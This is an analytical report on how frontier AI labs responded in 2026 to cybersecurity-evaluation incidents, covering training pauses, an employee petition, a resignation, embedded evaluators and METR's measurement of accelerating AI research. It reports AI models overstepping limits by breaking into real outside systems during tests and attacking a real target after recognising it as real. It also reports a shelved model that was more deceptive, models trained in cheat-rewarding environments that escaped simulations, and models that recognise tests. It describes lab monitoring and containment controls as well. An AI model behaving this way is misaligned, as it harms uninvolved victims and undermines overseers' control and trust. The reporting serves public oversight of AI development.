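Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and found six in which it had broken into real systems. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the earliest incident happened in April. Neither of the two victims Anthropic had managed to contact had noticed anything. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing firm, Irregular, had left an internet connection open, so Claude had not needed to escape the test environment.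 Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, so Claude mostly treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise.

In July Anthropic thought these incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' values. It noted that its newest model had stopped after recognizing that a target was real, although an older one, Opus 4.7, had carried on. Its assessment a month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), was harsher. It blamed poor operational security, but also the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. A lab that blames its models' behavior as well as a contractor's settings has a reason to change its training, rather than just fix the settings and continue.

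Meta had used the same testing firm, Irregular. It said an error by Irregular had given one of its models internet access, and the model had then exploited a flaw in an outside service, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Anthropic had told Irregular on July 27 about its own incidents, and Irregular had begun an investigation. Meta may have learned of its problem through Irregular, though neither company has said so. If it did, OpenAI's disclosure led to Meta's in 15 days, through Anthropic and then Irregular.

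### What the employees asked for

The "Pacing the Frontier" petition appeared a week after OpenAI's disclosure and two days before Anthropic's. It asked Washington to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development, but did not ask any lab to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that the signatories he had talked to did not want a pause, but that companies wanted the option of one later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

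The petition's signatories included Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, head of safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the petition as companies within hours. Allwork.Space's *More than 1100 tech workers urge U.S. to back global effort* (2026) names two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, as the petition's supporters. By August 2 it had 1,324 signatures, according to Willison (2026).

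Support varied a lot between labs. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a count from the first evening that compares signatures with LinkedIn employee numbers. About 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff. If alarm about the breach had been the main reason for signing, we might have expected the highest rate at OpenAI, where it happened. The ranking fits better with differences in outlook from before July, although employees at a lab in crisis may also have worried more about speaking out.

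The breach probably won signatures for a petition effort that was already under way. Nolan writes that a wave of rogue AI incidents prompted the petition, but only OpenAI's incident was public by July 28. The petition is about labs automating their own research, and Anthropic had already called in June for a way to pace that work. Organizing the petition from scratch in a week would also have been hard, since more than 1,200 people at competing companies signed it and OpenAI helped shape the wording.

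Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the petition understated the danger. He objected that "emerging risks" could mean either today's security incidents or an AI that replaces humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was ambiguous but thought the signatories were right to use it, because it let people support preparing for a slowdown without agreeing on how large the danger was or whether it was time to act.

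### The work that OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

On August 18, OpenAI described the largest of its pauses in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Both labs stopped some reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks in simulated settings called environments and learns from the scores it receives.

| Lab | Work stopped | When | Position when the lab reported it |
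|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use internet tools | Immediately after the breach | Some jobs running again under new controls |
| OpenAI | Internal work on Astra that did not meet new security rules | From August 7 | Many jobs still paused on August 18 |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, dates not given | Largest planned run still on hold on August 18 |
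| Anthropic | Cybersecurity tests | From July 23 | Running again by August 31 |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for unreleased models | "Several weeks", dates not given | Most reinforcement learning running again by August 31 |

OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down, the breach and Astra. Astra had played no part in the breach, but on August 6 the company concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a critical model could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The company's safety framework required stronger safeguards at that level before development continued. OpenAI acted on the possibility and did not confirm the rating until September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026).

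The breach probably explains the reinforcement learning pause better than Astra does. OpenAI described the pause in the past tense on August 18. If the two weeks were already over, the pause had started by August 4, at least two days before the company reached its conclusion about Astra. But OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). That statement may be true even if the breach led to the pause, since OpenAI could have been preparing some of the safeguards before the breach made them urgent.

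OpenAI also extended its automated monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff must then pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. A model could therefore continue for about an hour after detection before anyone had to stop it.

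This monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers. OpenAI does not monitor everything this way, so monitoring takes a smaller share of the company's total computing power. If the covered activity took up 30% of that total, monitoring would take another 6%. Unlike a two-week pause, monitoring would keep using computing power for as long as it continued.

OpenAI was under commercial pressure when it paused training. Its second-quarter revenue was $6.7 billion and its operating loss was $12.3 billion, according to *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Anthropic's revenue for the quarter was more than $11.5 billion. Altman said OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones. Some observers quoted by Liu suspected labs might begin to use safety as an excuse for training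 runs that had gone badly, since outsiders cannot easily tell the difference.

Anthropic's pause was narrower than some reports suggested. Its own account mentions a pause only in the higher-risk environments, whereas Nolan writes that it "paused training of unreleased models for several weeks". During the pause, Anthropic built a system that watches for escape attempts, blocks them and alerts a person. Some environments were still off on August 31 because they needed either manual review or a newer version of that system.

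Press accounts also left unclear when Anthropic made its largest shift of staff. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* describes Anthropic moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy alongside the pauses. Anthropic had started moving them in April, after deciding that its defences were not keeping up with Mythos and its own growing use of AI agents. By early summer, most of the teams involved had met the company's conditions for returning to their usual work.

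That April, Anthropic had also stopped changing the reinforcement learning environments it used for its main models. The freeze lasted about a month, and the company found problems in more than 10% of the environments. Some rewarded models for cheating, and others contained broken tasks. Anthropic was therefore already spending heavily on security and holding back some work for safety reasons before the breach.

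### Anthropic's claim that it did not need to pause

On August 14, according to Axios, Anthropic said that it would not have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. The company was probably holding back some training at the time. If the pause on higher-risk environments lasted "several weeks", meaning at least three, and was over by August 31, it had begun by about August 10. The statement is compatible with that pause, because Anthropic was denying that it needed a general pause while stopping particular environments. But readers in mid-August had no way of knowing about the narrower pause.

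The risk report was also out of date. It covered the period to July 15 (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*), which ended before OpenAI had disclosed the breach and before Anthropic had found its own incidents. Anthropic did take recent cybersecurity incidents into account when it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubted the company's assurance that its monitoring would catch models behaving badly, because Anthropic had not noticed the earlier break-ins until events at OpenAI made it look.

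Anthropic also disclosed a more capable internal model, Model 2, which it did not plan to release. The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it never intends to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026), so the decision not to release Model 2 was not a response to the breach. Its staff were already using the model heavily for coding and for generating data. Keeping a model from customers does little to slow a lab's research if its own researchers can use it. Outsiders who count only public releases could mistake the decision for restraint.

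### Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI

Meta said it was investigating its incident, but an investigation is much weaker evidence of caution than a pause. US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to question the company's containment and ask who had approved the reduced safeguards. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Meta had launched its first coding agent the day before its disclosure. OpenAI's breach two weeks earlier had evidently not stopped the launch.

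Google DeepMind's visible response came from its employees. The signatories included Dragan, chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon, and Neel Nanda, who had also signed the "Right to Warn" letter in 2024. Their signatures show support for preparing to slow down, but they don't show whether Google DeepMind checked its tests or held back any training.

xAI was the one frontier lab conspicuously missing from the petition, according to Mowshowitz. He also reports that Elon Musk had said some months earlier that xAI had no safety department because everyone there was responsible for safety. With no such department, nobody at xAI would have had the specific job of reading OpenAI's disclosure and asking whether the same thing could happen there. But staff may have done this anyway, and their absence from a petition says little about xAI's test environments.

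### Why Anthropic stopped

Anthropic's first stop, a halt to its cybersecurity tests on July 23, came five days before the petition and 26 days before OpenAI announced its training pause, so neither could have caused it. Two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act the same day, citing the breach, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The timing was probably too close for the bill to have caused the halt, but the threat of new rules may have influenced what Anthropic did later.

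Anthropic's own incidents were the immediate reason it stopped testing. A few hours into its review, it had found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. But the first of those incidents had gone unnoticed for about three months, and Anthropic says it began the review because of OpenAI's disclosure. That explanation is credible partly because it is embarrassing for Anthropic to admit that a competitor's disclosure led it to a failure its own monitoring had missed.

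The case for a common cause is still good. Models at several labs had become capable enough to break into real systems, and the labs were all testing that ability with some safeguards turned off. Anthropic's security work in April also shows that it was becoming more careful three months before the shock. If OpenAI had disclosed nothing, a victim or another review would probably have exposed the problem eventually.

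However, a common cause does not explain which part of Anthropic's work changed in July. The company admits that its spring security effort had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside firms. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic stopped those evaluations. It later asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to block internet access by default, check the environment before each test and monitor the model in real time. The breach therefore changed an area that the earlier effort had overlooked, as we would expect if the breach had an effect of its own.

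OpenAI's disclosure also gave Anthropic technical information, and Anthropic thanked OpenAI for publishing it. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments, where models could earn rewards by cheating, and tested it in simulations based partly on the Hugging Face breach. The model tended to break out of its simulated environment and attack simulated companies. Anthropic's publicly available models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment gave Anthropic a reason to go beyond closing the open connection and keep repairing its training.

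The cause of the reinforcement learning pause is less certain, because Anthropic didn't say when it started. Nolan reports that some people in the industry credited the petition with both labs' pauses. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon asked whether the pauses were a "success story" for the petition. It might have made a pause easier to defend inside Anthropic. But Amodei had signed it, so it expressed the managers' existing views as much as it pressured them.

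OpenAI's announcement may have done more to get Anthropic to disclose its pause than to cause the pause. By August 18 OpenAI looked like the more careful company, which Axios called "a bit of a script flip", and 13 days later Anthropic published its own account. Anthropic also had other reasons to publish, since it had promised more information about the incidents and was answering questions from Congress. Competition over reputation can at least encourage labs to disclose what they have stopped, which matters because rivals can copy only the measures they know about.

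We think OpenAI's breach made Anthropic more careful, mainly by prompting a search that exposed Anthropic's own failures. In the terms used earlier, this is closest to deterrence in which a rival blames the crisis on carelessness, because the strongest changes concerned the same fault. The pause in higher-risk training went somewhat beyond fixing that fault. Anthropic did not slow its development as a whole, and on September 2 Casar was still asking whether it would hold back training runs comparable to OpenAI's.

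The pauses are weaker evidence that labs will give up a lead for safety. A company whose models attack strangers can face lawsuits, new laws and angry customers, so it has selfish reasons to pause until it fixes the problem. Both pauses were also partial. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks* (2026) accuses the labs of paying lip service to a coordinated slowdown while they continued to train and release models.

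Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023, was more positive about OpenAI's pause. She argued that pacing should mean taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether a lab does so by choice or because it has to. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

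### OpenAI's second pause and the shelved model

OpenAI paused again within weeks. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it reported halting the training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. This pause was broader than the August one, which had left smaller-scale training and evaluations running. The incident showed that the summer's new controls had not fully solved the problem.

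During the second pause, news broke that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks. Cancelling a planned release is stronger evidence of restraint than pausing training, because customers and competitors can see that a product is missing. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

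OpenAI's November rules go further than its August safeguards. Frontier training now has no live internet access, and the company continually uses its strongest models to test its containment. A central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt the job. This limit is separate from the hour that the August procedure allowed for detecting and investigating a problem. OpenAI must also set out evidence that a model is safe, and review that evidence before the model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release.

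Anthropic may have had some training on hold at the same time, since it had not said when its remaining high-risk environments would restart. If so, that pause was left over from July and was not a response to OpenAI's new incident.

Anthropic announced a much larger delay on November 30, when Amodei published an essay on pacing. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that the company had put off pre-training its next model until at least January because of safety and security concerns. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, so delaying it delays every later stage. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models.

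That announcement came 132 days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach and 60 days after its second pause ended. By then, Anthropic was under pressure of its own after a public resignation there, so the dates alone are not enough to link the delay to OpenAI.

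## A resignation at Anthropic and the pledges to slow down, September 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation on Tuesday, September 8, put Anthropic under pressure almost three months before the company announced its delay. Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic and was leaving the industry, according to Hajdari (2026). The crisis was unusual because he accused a rival as well as his own employer, and because the heads of three rival labs publicly agreed with Anthropic's chief executive four days after he resigned.

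### Coxon's warning

Coxon wrote that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). In his post on X, he described Anthropic and OpenAI as focused on beating each other, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

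Coxon said in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left because models were improving faster and becoming harder to monitor, partly because they "know when they're being tested". If a model can recognize a test, its good behavior during the test is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. He also pointed to the summer's break-ins at several labs. He gave up his equity to leave, about ten weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. This makes it easier to believe he meant what he wrote, but it isn't evidence that his forecast is right.

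Other researchers had given similar warnings for years, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asks why Coxon's spread so much further. One answer is that senior colleagues agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". The computer scientist Cal Newport, who is critical of such claims, found the replies from current employees more shocking than the resignation.

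The audience was also more willing to listen. Connor Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, attributes this to the Hugging Face breach, a recent Anthropic report on users whose research could have helped them build biological weapons, and the cumulative effect of many warnings.

By the end of the week, members of Congress were pressing Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the House in session and act on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had already announced the previous week that they would propose a ban on superintelligent AI and a temporary pause in advanced development, according to Common Dreams. The day before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had warned that the world was unprepared and said he expected developers to slow down voluntarily, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Coxon therefore brought a large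 audience to an argument already under way in Congress and at OpenAI.

### Nine hours on September 12

Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, gives the order of events on the following Saturday.

| Eastern time | Person | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 a.m. | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower development |
| 11 a.m. | Elon Musk, SpaceX | Quoted the essay and wrote "Dario is right" |
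| 12:30 p.m. | Sam Altman, OpenAI | Wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" |
| 7 p.m. | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Called the direction correct but said the details needed work |

Musk's position had changed the most, because his AI company was the only frontier lab missing from the employees' petition in July. Altman's had changed less, because days before the essay, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, had written that the company would support international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop, "even if that means slowing the advancement of model ..." (ABC News, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, 2026). Hassabis had already proposed an industry standards body that summer.

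The quoted posts do not specify a model, a date or a length of delay. Musk and Altman replied within two and a half hours, so they were endorsing a general direction rather than a plan their companies had studied. Mark Zuckerberg did not join them, and ABC News reports that he pushed back against a coordinated slowdown.

Coxon's accusation gave rivals little opportunity to recruit Anthropic's staff or win its customers, because he had also worked at OpenAI and condemned the race itself. OpenAI could gain more from appearing to take the warning seriously than from criticizing Anthropic. Toy companies that had recalled nothing in 2007 were in a similar position, because the public doubted a practice common to the whole industry.

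### Why Amodei changed his mind

Amodei wrote that two things had convinced him. One was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The other was OpenAI's breach. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that a more capable group of agents with similarly bad behavior might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He wanted every frontier company to act as if the breach had happened to it.

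Executives rarely say that a competitor's failure changed their own policy, so this is unusually direct evidence of one lab influencing another. Anthropic had responded narrowly to OpenAI's disclosure in July by looking for the same fault in its own tests. By September, Amodei was drawing a general conclusion about the speed of development, which is closer to caution spreading from one lab to another.

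We should still discount Amodei's account a little, because it suits Anthropic to make a competitor's accident the leading example of danger, although he also mentioned Anthropic's own incidents. He was also moving in this direction before the breach. In June, he wrote that the policies safety advocates had been promoting were "not enough" and gave Claude Mythos as the main evidence of new risks. Faster progress was a common cause, since it affected several labs. The breach probably strengthened and hastened a change that had already begun. Amodei did not list Coxon's resignation among his reasons, though it may have affected when he published.

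### The three steps

The essay proposed three steps that companies and governments could take in any order.

The first was to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with lasting, employee-like access to a lab. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step regardless of what its competitors did.

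The second step was for frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on how fast AI could advance unchecked. Amodei noted that some of this would be legally difficult and need government support. The third was for democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) sets out Amodei's levels of international agreement. He thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible. Testing models before release under a global standards body would, in his view, be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side with its deterrent.

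Amodei hoped that slowing down could buy "an extra year or two" for research on aligning models. But he also wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as they led China, because otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them. If that lead is less than a year, companies in democratic countries cannot gain the time he wanted by coordinating among themselves, and would also need China to slow down.

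International cooperation has advanced only slightly. In his second essay, Amodei welcomed the White House's steps in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. A hotline could help after an accident, but it does not limit what either country builds. The White House announced the hotline alongside a state visit, which diplomats would normally have begun planning well before September 12.

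### Evaluators inside the labs

Anthropic acted quickly on the commitment it had made alone. On September 18, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that the consulting firm would test Anthropic's models and their safeguards. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. On October 15, 33 days after the essay, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for METR, the nonprofit that had helped invent safety frameworks. Anthropic was also using SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and was in early talks with Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's models had attacked.

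The pledge made Anthropic's existing relationship with METR broader and more lasting. METR staff had been working at Anthropic since August 12, a month before the essay, and had reviewed the company's risk reports earlier in the year. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its case about the risks of automated research.

Six METR employees now have desks and company equipment at Anthropic. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, but it can require them to remove some sensitive information, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). Readers may therefore learn that METR considers a risk high without seeing why.

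An evaluator's independence also depends on where its money comes from. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold its shares or depend on it financially. METR took no payment for its autumn assessment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Accenture's position is more awkward because it makes money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI. Anthropic acknowledges there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation, and no standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

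According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told TechCrunch that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access to assess well.

The argument for having evaluators inside a lab rests partly on the breach. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders had often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. The problems behind the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, so tests of a final version could not have caught them. Many risks also depend on a company's own procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Apollo, which tests models for deception, has an interest in this argument, since it said it was taking steps to become an embedded evaluator.

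Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. After the breach, OpenAI had already used outside investigators, including METR and Redwood Research, but an investigation of one incident ends when the report is finished. Altman's promise will be comparable to Anthropic's only when OpenAI names a team and gives it continuing access.

If OpenAI does, embedded evaluation will be one of the clearest examples of a safety practice spreading from one frontier lab to another. It would also fit the pattern of the exit agreements in 2024, when a rival readily adopted a reform that did not directly delay its models.

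### OpenAI postpones its stock market listing

Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. The news came out on the same Saturday as Amodei's essay, but Altman had given the interview on Friday. The essay could have caused the postponement only if he knew what Amodei was about to publish. Coxon's resignation three days before the interview could have influenced him, as could OpenAI's own breach.

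Postponing a listing is a bigger sacrifice than posting agreement online, since employees and investors must wait longer to sell their shares. But it does not slow research directly, and OpenAI had other reasons to wait, including its heavy losses and the turnover among its senior executives. A company in that position might delay for commercial reasons but prefer to talk about safety.

Anthropic went ahead with its own listing in November. Each company could argue that its choice helped safety, because private ownership spares managers from pressure over quarterly results, while a listing forces a company to disclose more. So whether a lab went public is a poor measure of whether it had become more careful than the other.

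### The White House accord

On September 29, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the six were Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The companies promised four layers of oversight: internal controls, internal audits, independent outside audits and board scrutiny.

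The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) and creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). The White House was considering whether to turn it into regulation.

The signatures show that the audits and controls in Amodei's plan were easier to accept than a coordinated slowdown. Zuckerberg had opposed such a slowdown two weeks earlier, but he publicly supported the accord's audits and controls. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". A company could satisfy all four layers and still build more capable models as fast as its auditors allowed.

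Board scrutiny would be a change for many companies, since most had promised very little of it in their safety frameworks. Its value depends on who controls the board, and Meta's directors could hardly overrule Zuckerberg on safety for long. Outside audits could be a stronger check than board scrutiny if the auditors can publish their findings. Anthropic cited the accord when it announced METR's access, but it had committed to that access 17 days before signing the accord, so the accord could spread the practice only to other companies.

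### How fast Anthropic was moving

On November 5, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees had spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, interviewing about 15 people and examining data on computing power, staffing and the performance of released and unreleased models.

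The main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into one scale. METR compared how fast AECI scores rose before and after October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the results.

| What METR estimated | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
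| Range under other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Estimate using models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Values METR would not find surprising | 1.3 to 3 times |

A pace of 1.9 means Anthropic progressed almost twice as fast as before. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models are less finely tuned to benchmarks than competitors' are.

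METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If that is right, the pace in the main estimate would have been about 1.2 times the old one without AI, rather than 1.9 times. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It also notes that the evidence came largely from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work could be slower.

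Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Mythos and otherwise steady progress. Adding recent internal models makes the acceleration much clearer. He also reports that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial speed-up, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the result.

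Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) points to an apparent contradiction. But METR was measuring progress since October 2025, and Amodei published his pledge in the eleventh month of that period. The assessment is therefore better evidence for his description of the problem than for the claim that he broke his word. A similar measurement of progress after September would be a fairer test of whether he kept his pledge.

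### What Anthropic removed from the assessment

METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to say when Anthropic had removed something and whether a conclusion depended on it.

The missing parts included an analysis of bottlenecks that might stop AI from accelerating research further. METR found no obvious ones over the next year, but outsiders cannot check how it reached that conclusion.

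Anthropic's reason for redacting is consistent with wanting a slower race, because publishing a method for speeding up research would help every competitor. Redacting also protects Anthropic's lead. Hidden capabilities reduce risk in Armstrong and colleagues' model of the race but undermine a truce in Fudenberg and Koh's. As a compromise, an evaluator could publish a conclusion without the technical details, but this would work only if rivals trusted the evaluator.

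The assessment also revealed a gap between what Anthropic had published and what it knew. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that in the private version Anthropic estimated a factor just below two and called it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was accurate, but less informative than "roughly two" would have been.

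The number mattered because Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had crossed it by November.

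Five days after METR's publications, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on the progress it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The policy allows either basis. Anthropic may have reached this decision without METR, but outside reviewers had just publicly questioned its earlier answer. The company was also about to sell shares to the public and could face lawsuits if it misled investors about something so important.

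### The second essay

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on November 30. He proposed that US legislation require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He used "full recursive self-improvement" to mean models that build their successors without human intervention or understanding.

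For the speed limit, he suggested a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. During that time, a lab could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version on its own as an experiment. It also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026).

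The length of the wait matters, as an invented example shows. Suppose a lab trains a better model every 60 days, and each new model makes research 20% faster than the last. Without a wait, the lab does the equivalent of 72 days' work at the old speed in each cycle. With a 14-day wait, it works at the old speed for 14 days and at the new speed for 46, which comes to about 69 days' work, or 4% less. With a 60-day wait, the next model arrives just as the lab may start using the current one, so research always relies on a model one generation behind.

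Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait almost worthless. If six more generations of Claude would put AI beyond human control, six such waits would delay this by only 84 days. Häggström thinks a company that believes it may destroy the world should stop regardless of what its competitors do. Supporters call this position "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". Amodei rejects it because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

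The six-week delay is a larger sacrifice, but investors did not seem worried by it. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading that day. AI shares had fallen after the calls for a slowdown in September, so perhaps investors had expected something worse or thought six weeks would cost little.

OpenAI also said it wanted to pace development, but by a different method. Altman wrote that progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be" because monitoring and safety cases, meaning documented arguments that a system is safe, have significant costs. OpenAI's slowdown would therefore come from the time its safeguards take. The review it now requires before staff can use a research model might delay that model by more or less than Anthropic's fixed 14-day wait. The fixed wait is easier to verify, but OpenAI's reviews can last longer for more concerning models.

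Both companies kept releasing models in October and November. Their definition of pacing allows continued progress, but the releases make a slowdown hard for outsiders to see.

### Alarm, politics or advantage?

There is good evidence that the alarm was real. Coxon gave up equity, Hubinger criticized his own employer's readiness, and METR independently confirmed that progress had accelerated. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports growing fear among dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI, who can see models that the public cannot and who spoke to Axios over several months.

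Politics can better explain why the leaders spoke on the same day. The midterm elections were less than eight weeks away, and Sanders and Casar were proposing a ban to Congress. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid harsher rules written by others. The executives may still have been sincere, since a chief executive who is frightened by AI may also prefer audits to a ban.

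Critics of the industry were less trusting. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen argued that voluntary slowdowns were not enough and that Congress had failed to act. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition was dangerous but objected to letting the leading company help set the rules, since it would keep its lead if every lab slowed down equally.

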